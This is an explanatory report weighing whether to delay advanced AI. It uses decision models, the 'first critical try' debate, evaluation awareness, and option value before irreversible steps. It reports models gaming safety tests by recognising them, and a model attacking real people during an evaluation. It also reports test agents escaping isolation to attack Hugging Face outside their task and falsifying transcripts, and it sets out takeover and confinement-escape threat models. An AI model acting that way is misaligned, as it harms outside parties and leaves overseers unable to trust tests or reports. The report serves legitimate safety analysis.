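# Whether to delay advanced AI when a first failure cannot be corrected

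## What is the decision, and who says advanced AI should be delayed?

Delaying advanced AI means holding back the most capable AI systems, by law, by agreement or by a company's own choice, so that researchers have longer to make them safe. The main argument for delay is that a sufficiently powerful AI might fail in a way that leaves no survivors able to repair it. Engineers usually make a technology safe by building it, seeing it fail and repairing it, but they couldn't do that here. The first critical try is the first time an AI has both the ability and the opportunity to cause such a catastrophe. If there is no second try, it looks sensible to wait until the odds of success are better. But waiting would also delay a technology that might cure diseases and prevent other disasters, and people disagree widely about how much a delay would improve the odds.

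In March 2023, an open letter brought the argument to the general public. It called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. That month, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that he had declined to sign because the letter asked for far too little. The laboratories did not pause. The wish for more time has since spread into the companies. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development.

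### What the words mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems that exist or are in development at a given time. GPT-4 was frontier AI in 2023 but no longer is. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The exact threshold matters little for the question of timing, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom deliberately leaves it vague in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the most detailed treatment of that question so far. The US government now also uses the term officially for AI in general, regardless of how capable a system is. In September 2026 an executive order rebranded AI as "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026).

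Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A system can be highly capable but badly aligned, and most worries about superintelligence concern that combination.

In this debate, "catastrophe" means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, but individual authors often define it more narrowly. The economist Li Gan counts only the irreversible loss of control. Bostrom's probabilities refer to extinction, and he points out that a misaligned superintelligence might well not kill everyone. Two people who both put the risk at 20 percent may therefore disagree about what is likely to happen.

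A delay is any later arrival of an AI capability or its deployment, whatever the cause. A pause is a deliberate stop for a period. Pacing means slowing the gains in capability without stopping them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A permanent ban has no end date, and a pause can become one. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett distinguishes past technology moratoriums that governments or scientists soon lifted, such as the voluntary one on recombinant DNA research in 1974, from those that later became indefinite bans in law.

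A pause can also delay advanced AI by less than people expect. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Anthropic recently postponed pretraining, the large first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) adds that the true figure is probably a little higher.

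### Launch now, launch later, or never launch

Models of when to deploy superintelligence treat deployment as a single event, the launch. Bostrom grants that there may instead be a long series of small advances and deployments, but he expects the same considerations to apply. In the simplified models, the options are to launch now, launch later, or never launch. The risk at launch is the probability of catastrophe that remains when the system is deployed.

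The standard way to compare options with uncertain results is expected value. You multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. A ticket with one chance in ten of paying $50 has an expected value of $5, so someone who cares only about average winnings should pay up to $5 for it.

This example for AI uses invented numbers. A launch that goes well is worth 100 units, a catastrophe 0, and a future without superintelligence 40. The risk of catastrophe at launch is 20 percent today, so launching now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100, or 80 units. Suppose safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, to 18 percent after one year, 16.2 after two and about 7 after ten. Waiting one year raises the expected value of a launch from 80 to 82 units. If each year of waiting loses 1 unit, for instance in lives that the technology would have saved,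 waiting the first year is still better than launching now. The second year adds only 1.8 units, and every later year adds less. The eighth year would add slightly under 1 unit, less than the wait loses, so the best plan is to wait seven years and launch at a risk of about 9.6 percent.

Other starting points give very different advice. In the table, every year of waiting again costs 1 unit.

| Risk at launch today | Yearly fall in risk | Value of launching now | Value of launching in a year | Value of never launching | Best choice |
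|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | one tenth | 95 | 94.5 | 40 | Launch now |
| 20% | one tenth | 80 | 81 | 40 | Wait seven years |
| 50% | one tenth | 50 | 54 | 40 | Wait sixteen years |
| 50% | none | 50 | 49 | 40 | Launch now |
| 70% | none | 30 | 29 | 40 | Never launch |

Both cases that start at 50 percent are equally dangerous today, but a long wait is best if research lowers the risk. Otherwise each year of waiting is a pure loss, and the choice is between launching now and never launching. A high probability of catastrophe is therefore not enough to justify a temporary delay, which helps only by lowering that probability. A high probability does make the same proportional reduction more valuable, since a tenth of 50 percent is more than a tenth of 5 percent, and a high enough probability can be a reason never to launch.

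Advocates of delay sometimes skip this step. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a worldwide halt, claims that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate countries to stop. That may be right, but the claim needs a second premise, either that the risk would fall during the halt or that a world without superintelligence is good enough to stay in permanently.

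So the answer depends on the present probability of catastrophe, how fast that probability falls, how much is lost by waiting, and whose interests count. The last is easy to miss because it is built into the units used to measure losses. On a person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. The losses from waiting are then large. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might have saved many of them. On an impersonal view, the lives of everyone who might ever live also count. Today's deaths are still losses, but they matter little compared with the loss of the entire future, so a long wait for a modest gain in safety is much easier to defend.

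### Danger that builds up and danger that comes all at once

Counting the harm of waiting as a flat 1 unit a year obscures the danger included in it, since a war or an engineered pandemic could strike during the delay. Researchers describe such risks with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet.

The probability of an event grows more slowly than the sum of its monthly hazards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month that lasts for a year. The monthly figures add up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, but the probability that the event happens within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is lower because each month's hazard applies only if the event has not already happened. The gap widens with time. Ten years at the same rate give a cumulative hazard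 of 1.2 but a probability of about 70 percent.

This kind of danger, which accumulates with time spent in some condition, is a state risk. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example. Unless somebody can deflect them, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk comes from taking a step, and it does not generally depend on how long the step takes or how long one waits first. Deploying a superintelligence is perhaps the clearest case. The distinction seems to go back to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and some authors, including Gan, say "step" instead of "transition".

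A state risk always gives some reason to hurry, since less time in the dangerous condition means less danger. With a transition risk, whether to hurry or wait depends on whether the step will be safer later.

The risk from launching and the risk from waiting have to be compared on the same scale. Suppose again that the risk at launch is 20 percent now and 18 percent after a year, and that the only aim is to avoid a catastrophe. Launching now gives an 80 percent chance of success. If other causes carry a hazard of 0.01 a year, waiting a year before launching raises that chance to about 81.2 percent, so waiting is better. If the hazard is 0.03, the chance after waiting is about 79.6 percent, so launching now is better. A difference of two percentage points in the background hazard is enough to reverse the advice, and nobody can measure the hazard that accurately.

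AI also poses both kinds of risk. A model already in use can do harm for as long as it runs, while training a stronger one brings a new danger because nobody yet knows its properties. Pacing, Gan argues, spreads the same gains in capability over more months, which adds state risk and doesn't change the transition risk of those gains. A pause removes the transition risk for as long as it lasts, but the models already deployed remain a danger. Neither makes the next step safer unless researchers learn something useful in the meantime. As Gan says, nobody has measured safety productivity, which is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe. If it is high, a short delay can reduce the risk a great deal, but if it is low, reaching the same level of safety could take years.

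### Who argues for what

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban. According to Bostrom, they regard disaster as almost certain, so their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls on nations to prohibit advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom thinks they want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. In his 2023 article in TIME, Yudkowsky guessed that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years or more, because humanity would have to get it right the first time.

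Bostrom has published two different answers. In 2003 he argued from the impersonal view that even very long technological delays can in theory be best if they lower the risk to humanity's survival. His 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Under many assumptions, it finds that the best course is to develop advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Bostrom may not have changed his mind, since the two papers count different people and the later one leaves the impersonal analysis for future work.

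Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, emphasises having the option to stop. He argues that governments and companies should prepare to restrain AI development in case stronger evidence shows that safety requires it, which he calls "building the brakes". He thinks a wiser civilisation would already be restraining AI quite a lot. He also accepts that the restraints actually available could do more harm than good, for example by concentrating power, even while serious risk remains.

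The researcher Nora Belrose argues in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would probably make things worse. She doubts that anyone can establish an effective global pause, and argues that the machinery needed to enforce one would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. She also predicts that alignment research would stall during a pause, because plausible but false ideas would take hold without new evidence to refute them. If research did stall in this way, the yearly fall in risk would be close to zero, which would remove most of the case for waiting.

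Amodei agrees that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By September 2026 he had come to support pacing. He argues that current models are so informative that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He still rejects a full stop, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland, responding for the AI Futures Project on 1 December 2026, wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, and thinks it will take many years of slowdown, rather than one or two, to make the risk very small.

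## Does alignment have to work on the first try?

Yudkowsky's case for a very long delay rests on his claim that humanity has to get superhuman AI right the first time. If he is wrong, developers can learn from their failures as other engineers do, and the main reason for delay disappears. Critics have disputed the claim since at least 2022. In 2026 both sides gained evidence, some of it from AI systems that attacked outsiders during tests.

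### The argument

Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay that MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, carries on its website. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. He and Soares made the case again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has four premises:

1. Developers can test their alignment methods only on systems that are too weak to take over.
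2. Sooner or later, the methods have to work on a system that is strong enough to take over.
3. The two situations differ in ways that can make a method work in one and fail in the other.
4. If the methods fail on the strong system, nobody will be in a position to repair them.

Alignment methods must therefore work on the first critical try, although nobody has tested them in the conditions that matter. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from this. He expects that researchers with a hundred years and unlimited retries would find out which ideas work, so he doesn't claim that alignment is impossible. His standard for success is also low, since he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people.

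*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, uses "Before" for the situation in which an AI sees no realistic way to take over and "After" for the situation in which it does. Suppose you were thinking of making your colleague Bob the dictator of your country. If you tested him first as mock dictator of a town, his good behaviour would tell you little about what he would do with an army, because the townspeople would be watching him and could still throw him out.

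### Can developers avoid the dangerous test?

Almost by definition, developers can test alignment methods only on systems too weak to take over, because a test on a stronger one would itself be a critical try. Training has the same limit. Developers usually let a model act, score the result and adjust the model to score better, but they can't do this with actions that would kill them.

Confinement might let researchers study a very capable model before the first critical try. Such a try requires opportunity as well as ability, and a model in a sealed building with no network connection lacks the opportunity. Yudkowsky doubts that confinement would hold, because he thinks a system much smarter than its operators could probably get out just by producing text for them to read. That is plausible for a system far beyond human level but less obvious for one only slightly beyond it, and if capability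 rises gradually, developers will build the slightly superhuman system first.

Developers could also stop at weak systems, so that their methods never have to work on a strong one. Yudkowsky replies that somebody else would then build the strong one. His essay allows one exception, a complete worldwide halt to progress in both chips and algorithms. The ban he and Soares now want would cover both.

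### Two meanings of "one try"

Some of the disagreement comes from the ambiguity of "first try". Yudkowsky means the first system able to win a conflict with humanity, and he says explicitly that people can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand. If the phrase meant the first general AI that anyone builds, the claim that alignment has to work on the first try would already be false, because laboratories have built many general systems that failed in many ways, and developers have corrected the later versions.

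The claim is much harder to dispute in that sense, but it also implies less. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, made this point in an early reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accuses Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. Christiano accepts that alignment has to succeed on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that nobody can learn about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He notes that researchers already have small models of alignment failures to experiment on, and standards, not yet met, for understanding a model's internal workings.

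Christiano replies that in most fields, when a product doesn't work, its makers have to find out why. But companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so he thinks nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He concludes that having only one critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one less. If he is right, a delay will help only if someone makes sure that researchers use the time.

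There may also be more than one critical try, because each stronger system and each rival developer's system could also fail in a way that cannot be corrected. If each of ten systems had an independent 2 percent chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. One success is therefore not enough unless early successes make later tries safer. Christiano expects they would, because aligned systems could speed up alignment research and give people convincing evidence of the danger.

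### How much can researchers learn beforehand?

The argument depends mostly on how well lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. Belrose thinks they carry over well, as long as researchers can keep observing how an AI behaves, choosing a correction and checking the result. She agrees that it is nearly impossible to get a complex system exactly right on the first try, which is why she wants to protect this feedback loop. As evidence, she points out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked mainly on theory, which she thinks did very little good. Once they had large language models, they learned to turn them into helpful assistants by training them on human feedback.

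Belrose also argues that developers have far better access to an AI than parents have to a child, because developers can read and change every number in a neural network. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, repeatedly adjusts all these numbers slightly to improve the network's score. She expects training to remove a secret plan to murder the operators because such a plan does nothing to improve the score.

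But a secret goal could improve the score. As Christiano had pointed out a year earlier, a capable enough AI with almost any goal would have reason to perform well in training to preserve its influence over the world. Training would then not select against the goal. Nobody has shown that training must produce such AIs, but good scores can't rule them out.

Optimists have since drawn another argument from pretraining. The researcher Garriga-Alonso says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that because models learn from human data, they come to understand human values "fairly innately". This makes it easier to tell a model what you want, but it doesn't ensure that the model will adopt the same goal. Christiano thought in 2022 that training would teach an AI an accurate picture of the world more reliably than a habit of being nice.

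Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only in systems above a certain level of capability, such as an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If deception first appears at a typical point, he reasons, then about half of all alignment problems will appear after it, when developers can no longer trust what they see. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. If they don't solve it, they die whatever the later problems are, and if they do, they can go on to study the rest. So the order in which the problems appear doesn't much change the overall odds. That seems right, but it depends heavily on researchers knowing whether they have really solved deception.

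Researchers might try to fake the dangerous situation by convincing a weaker AI that it could seize power, and training it not to. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the dangerous AI would be too smart to fall for the trick and would work out its real options in detail. Predicting its behaviour from the weaker AI's would require a theory of how minds change as they become more capable, and researchers could not test that theory beforehand.

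Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with Newtonian mechanics, which passed nearly every test for two centuries. One of the few signs of trouble was a small anomaly in the orbit of Mercury. If aliens had offered humanity great wealth during that time for making an interstellar delivery, and threatened to destroy it if the delivery failed, physicists would have had abundant evidence that they were ready. But their calculations would have been wrong at speeds close to that of light.

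The comparison shows that a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions, but not how often. Newton's theory was also accurate enough to take people to the Moon. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers occasionally succeed on the first try when they thoroughly understand what they are building, but they think AI researchers are nowhere near that level of understanding. They have a good case about the current level, but how much understanding is enough depends on how different After is from Before.

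### Tests that the model recognises

Bob behaves well in the town partly because he knows people are watching. Researchers can now measure how often AI models consider whether they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the latest results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings by 凤凰网科技, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of the runs in one test. Other companies' models do this too. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level in a few months.

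A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it and still behave normally. Anthropic tried to measure how much such awareness changes behavior by examining the model's internal activity during Anthropic's own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored high enough in 43 percent of transcripts to suggest that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 36 percent for the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much, so it is hard to know how much to discount the test results.

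Passing a safety test could be much weaker evidence of alignment if misaligned models can recognise the test. Suppose developers think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned, and they have a test that catches 90 percent of misaligned models and never flags an aligned one. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80), or about 2.4 percent. Now suppose that misaligned models usually recognise the test and behave well, so it catches only 10 percent of them. After a pass, the chance of misalignment is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.80), or about 18.4 percent, which is only slightly below the original 20 percent.

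A failed test is still informative. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation, an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos 5, attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

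Researchers can also make tests more realistic. AISI built one that imitates the working environment of a coding agent inside an AI company (an agent is an AI that carries out multi-step tasks on its own). Models were substantially less likely to consider that they might be in a test there than in Petri, the Anthropic testing tool that AISI had started from. So developers can recover some of the lost information, though perhaps not for long. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that help people catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

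### Gradual or sudden

If capability rises in small steps, After may differ only slightly from the last stage of Before. Christiano sees no foreseeable way of building AI that would require an alignment method to survive one big leap. He expects developers to keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increases. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities for long, because developers constantly train for impressive results, which would select against systems that held back. People should therefore see an AI do something slightly less impressive before any AI can develop a decisive weapon.

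Belrose's case rests mainly on gradual progress. Performance improves with computing power at a diminishing rate, so she expects each generation of models to be only modestly stronger than the last. Developers can then use well-tested older models to help align each new one. She attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to a fast takeoff, a rapid and discontinuous jump in capability, and she agrees with Yudkowsky about how such a jump would affect the feedback loop. Transformer reports that progress has been more incremental than some people feared, which has let researchers improve their methods from one model to the next.

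Defenders of the argument reply that a small gain in ability can greatly change what an AI can do. A burglar who knows five digits of a six-digit code can't open the safe until he learns the last one. A commenter on *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a system that could take over with 95 percent confidence is in a significantly new environment, even if weaker systems had already faced worse odds.

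Gradual progress can also be fast. In 2022 Christiano thought the world would probably go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable within years, perhaps months. He may since have become less confident in a slow takeoff, which he defines as the world economy taking four years to double before it first doubles in a single year. A participant in the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, who had just spoken to Christiano, says he recently put the chance of a slow takeoff at only 40 percent.

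The two pictures can also be combined. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* predicts gradual improvement up to an AI that can do research on its own, then a jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it. The commenter thinks it may be hard to stop at a system that can do research but isn't yet much more competent than people. On this view, the long record of steady progress is weak evidence about the last step.

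### Partial failures and early warnings

A failure might also stop short of catastrophe. Yudkowsky describes a single misaligned system that overpowers everyone with advanced technology. Christiano thinks this would happen if someone handed us an extraordinarily powerful AI today, but he considers it very unlikely because he expects other AIs to have transformed human research first, or to have killed people in a more mundane way. Yet he also sees a good chance of an abrupt coup in which AI systems permanently disempower humans, who would have little opportunity to resist. He disagrees with Yudkowsky more about how such a world would come about than about whether a failure there could be final.

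Some people hope that several superintelligences would keep one another in check. Yudkowsky and Soares find this wildly implausible, and add that the arrangement would also have to work the first time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly like earlier technologies, offer a different reason for optimism. They argue that a system would have to prove reliable in less critical work long before anyone gave it control over consequential decisions. This would catch an AI that is merely unreliable, but it is less useful against one that behaves well while it is weak, as in the Bob example.

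Even a badly misaligned AI might give people a warning. An AI with a 10 percent chance of taking over might try anyway because it expects stronger AIs to arrive soon, which makes this its best opportunity. It would probably fail, and people would then know it was misaligned. The commenter who argued that 95 percent confidence is a new environment accepts that this could happen.

The closest thing to such a warning so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models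 and data. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined it anyway, mainly to learn how the test scored them. They weren't trying to take over anything larger.

This incident fits the critics' view. Hundreds of misaligned agents acted together for days, nobody died, and OpenAI gave outside researchers more than a thousand transcripts to study. Developers now know about a kind of failure that few had seen before, and they can work on it while AI systems are still weak enough for people to stop.

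It also gives the defenders some support. Together the agents reached results that none could have reached alone, so testing them one at a time would probably have missed the danger. The records were also imperfect. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, and they had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable for much of the reading. A more capable group of agents might have left less evidence.

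A record of survived failures is also biased, because people can study only the failures that leave someone alive to study them. A long list of recoveries therefore can't show that every failure is recoverable. The incident is good evidence that researchers can learn from weak systems, but they can infer little from it about what a strong one would do.

Warnings matter only if people act on them, and Christiano is not confident they would. In 2019 he thought humanity had about even odds of rising to such a challenge, and the response to COVID made him more pessimistic.

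### Losing control without a single moment

The argument so far depends on a moment when an AI could take over and either does or doesn't. People could also lose control gradually, without any AI attacking them. Suppose hospitals, banks and ministries hand more of their work to AI systems every year because the systems are cheaper and better. At first they can switch the systems off and go back to human staff. Ten years later the staff have retired, and a shutdown would stop payments and food deliveries. If the systems then turn out to have the wrong goals, shutting them down to correct them would do more harm than people could accept.

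Growing dependence on AI could reach a point of no return, after which correction is no longer possible. This could happen years before the harm, without anyone noticing. *A Closer Look at Before and After* also allows for an early point of no return, since it sets the deadline for alignment at the point when an AI could either kill everyone or resist being aligned. With growing dependence, each decision to hand over more work is another try, but people wouldn't know which try was the last. Delaying a single launch wouldn't solve this. People would also have to preserve their ability to manage without the systems.

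AI that speeds up AI research could also leave too little time for correction. Suppose it would normally take twelve months to get from a system that researchers can safely study to one that could win a conflict. If AI makes research ten times as fast, it would take about five weeks. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after the period it covered, so at the faster pace its lessons would have arrived too late.

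Christiano replies that AI would speed up alignment research as well. He expects AI to help usefully with alignment well before it can double the pace of AI research, and he thinks people could check its work, because checking a result is much easier than producing one in almost every field. He admits this doesn't solve the problem, since AIs might fail at alignment as humans have. Getting this help also requires someone to direct AI labour towards safety, and companies have commercial reasons to direct it elsewhere.

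### How likely the premise has to be

Researchers have learned a lot from weak systems, including how those systems fail, so the claim that nothing learned before the critical try counts is wrong. This helps the case for a temporary delay, since extra years of experiments are useful only if the lessons carry over to the critical try.

A weaker version of the claim that alignment has to work on the first try still holds. At some point people will probably build so much AI, or depend on it so heavily, that some failures would be permanent. Part of the evidence that the systems are safe will then come from conditions that differ from the real ones. Gradual progress and better tests can narrow the difference, but nobody has a way to remove it.

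This version doesn't imply that disaster is nearly certain. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critical response to the book, calls an AI takeover plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's argument that the probability is above 98 percent. The case for delay doesn't need so high a figure. The risk at launch is the chance of a serious alignment failure multiplied by the chance that such a failure would be permanent. The 20 percent in the running example could come from a 40 percent chance of failure and a 50 percent chance that a failure would be permanent.

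In that example, research removes a tenth of the risk each year, and each year of waiting loses 1 unit out of 100. If repairable failures cause no loss, waiting a year is worthwhile whenever the risk of permanent failure at launch is above 10 percent. A 40 percent chance of serious failure exceeds that threshold if more than one in four such failures would be permanent, and a 20 percent chance exceeds it if more than one in two would be. If waiting lost only a tenth of a unit a year, a risk of just over 1 percent would be enough to justify it.

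These thresholds also depend on how well lessons from the laboratory carry over to real conditions. If only half of the safety gain carries over, the risk falls by a twentieth each year instead of a tenth. The threshold at the original loss from waiting then doubles to 20 percent, and waiting only just breaks even in the running example.

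## How much is it worth to wait and learn before an irreversible step?

So far in this report, waiting has helped because safety research made the system less dangerous. Waiting can also help when the system doesn't change, if people learn in the meantime whether it is dangerous. They can then deploy it if it is safe and hold it back if it isn't. Economists have studied this reason for delay since the 1970s, at first for decisions about forests and roads. They found that a good average outcome isn't enough to justify an irreversible step when useful information is on the way.

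### A worked example

Suppose a company has built an AI system that has a 95% chance of being good and a 5% chance of being bad. Deploying a good system is worth 100 units, while deploying a bad one does 1,000 units of damage that nobody can undo. The expected value of deploying now is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 units. Not deploying is worth zero, so a company that looks only at expected value would deploy.

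Now suppose that waiting one period reveals for certain whether the system is good or bad, but lowers the prize to 90. The company then deploys a good system and gets 90, or shelves a bad one and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.95 × 90, or 85.5 units, almost twice as much as deploying at once. The company gains because it can choose differently for good and bad systems, even though the system itself is no safer. Waiting would still be better if the delay cut the prize to 48.

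The advice changes if the damage is small and repairable. If a bad system does only 50 units of damage and the company can then fix it, deploying now is worth 95 − 2.5, or 92.5 units. Waiting is still worth 85.5, so the company should deploy and learn from any failure, as engineers usually do.

Real tests are imperfect. Suppose the test catches a bad system with probability d and never rejects a good one. The company will sometimes deploy a bad system that passed, so waiting is worth 85.5 − 50 × (1 − d), or 35.5 + 50d. This exceeds 45, the value of deploying at once, when d is above 0.19, so even a fairly poor test can justify waiting. A test that catches 90 percent of bad systems makes waiting worth 80.5. But if bad systems can recognise the test and it catches only 10 percent of them, waiting is worth 40.5, and the company would do better to deploy at once. If the 90 percent test also rejects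 some good systems, waiting remains worthwhile until it rejects roughly two in five of them.

### Forests and factories

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) introduced this argument. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Nobody knows exactly how much people will value the forests later, so a planner might replace each uncertain value with its average and compare the totals. Henry showed that planners who do this choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are risk-neutral (they care only about average results). He called this the irreversibility effect.

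Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument in a few lines of algebra. A planner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods, and development is permanent. Before the second period the planner learns θ, which stands for everything that was uncertain. If the planner preserves the land at first and then picks the better option, the expected benefit in the second period is

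E[max{B(preserve, θ), B(develop, θ)}].

A planner who compares averages in effect settles the second choice in advance, and expects only

max{E[B(preserve, θ)], E[B(develop, θ)]}.

The first expression can't be smaller than the second, because picking the better option in each case is at least as good as picking one option for all cases. The difference is the option value of waiting. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older idea also called option value. In the AI example the first expression is 85.5 and the second is 35.5, so the option value is 50, which is the expected damage that the information prevents. Fisher says that comparing averages may seem irrational, but that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including him, have done it.

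Companies face the same problem when they invest. Pindyck notes in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that most investment is largely irreversible but can be delayed. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck developed the idea in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, where a firm has to decide whether to build a factory before it knows the future price of its product. In a version with invented numbers, the factory costs 1,000 and would earn 100 in its first year, then either 150 or 50 a year forever, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected earnings are worth 1,100 today, so building now yields an expected profit of 100. If the firm waits a year to learn the price, it builds only if the price is high. That gives it an even chance of a profit of 650, which is worth about 295 today. The firm should therefore wait, even though the factory passes the usual test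 of being worth more than it costs.

Dixit and Pindyck compare the opportunity to make an irreversible investment to a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Using the option gives up the chance to wait and see how the price moves. Fisher proves that their option value is formally the same as the option value used in environmental economics. The right to postpone is valuable only if the decision-maker will learn something while still free to act on it.

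### When waiting gains nothing

A chapter on cost-benefit analysis from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists three requirements for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Advocates of delaying AI often establish the first two and assume the third. If the company in the example waits and learns nothing, its odds stay the same but the payoff shrinks, so waiting is worth 35.5 units, compared with 45 for deploying at once. If alignment research stalled during a pause, as Belrose predicts, AI developers would be in roughly this position.

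Waiting is also worth only 35.5 units if people can learn about the danger only by deploying the system. A small trial might avoid this problem. Suppose the company first deploys the system at a tenth of full scale, which yields 10 units if it is good and −100 if it is bad. The company learns from the trial which it is and, if the system is good, deploys it at full scale for 81 more units. The expected value is 0.95 × 91 − 0.05 × 100, or about 81.5 units, which is nearly as much as a perfect test would give.

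Starting with a small trial works only if the trial does proportionally small damage. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice harms fewer people if fewer people use it. But a system that could escape its operators and copy itself might do the full 1,000 units of damage from a single building, so even a small trial of it is a first critical try. The trial's expected value then falls to about 36.5, below that of deploying at full scale.

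Delay can also be irreversible. People who die while a useful technology is on hold can't be saved by it later. A developer that waits may lose its lead to one that doesn't test at all, and a temporary ban may become permanent. In the original example, where waiting reveals everything, delay is still better unless the chance of a permanent ban exceeds about 47 percent. If the test catches only 30 percent of bad systems, an 11 percent chance is enough to make waiting worse.

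The environmental economist Kolstad pointed out that a society may invest heavily in pollution controls and then learn, too late to recover the money, that the pollution does little harm. Rules and machinery for stopping AI could also be hard to undo. Irreversibility is a reason to choose whichever option leaves more valuable choices open, which isn't necessarily the one with less technology.

### More information can justify less caution

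*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) showed that, for some kinds of choice but not others, people should be more careful to keep their options open when they expect to learn more in the future than they previously thought.

Epstein counts one source of information as better than another if every decision-maker would do at least as well with it. He then asks how the first decision changes when better information will arrive before the second. If the first decision is whether to take an all-or-nothing step that fixes everything afterwards, and it was right to hold off when people expected little information, it is still right when they expect more. Similarly, a planner who can choose how much farmland to pave over should pave less now if he will learn more before his next decision.

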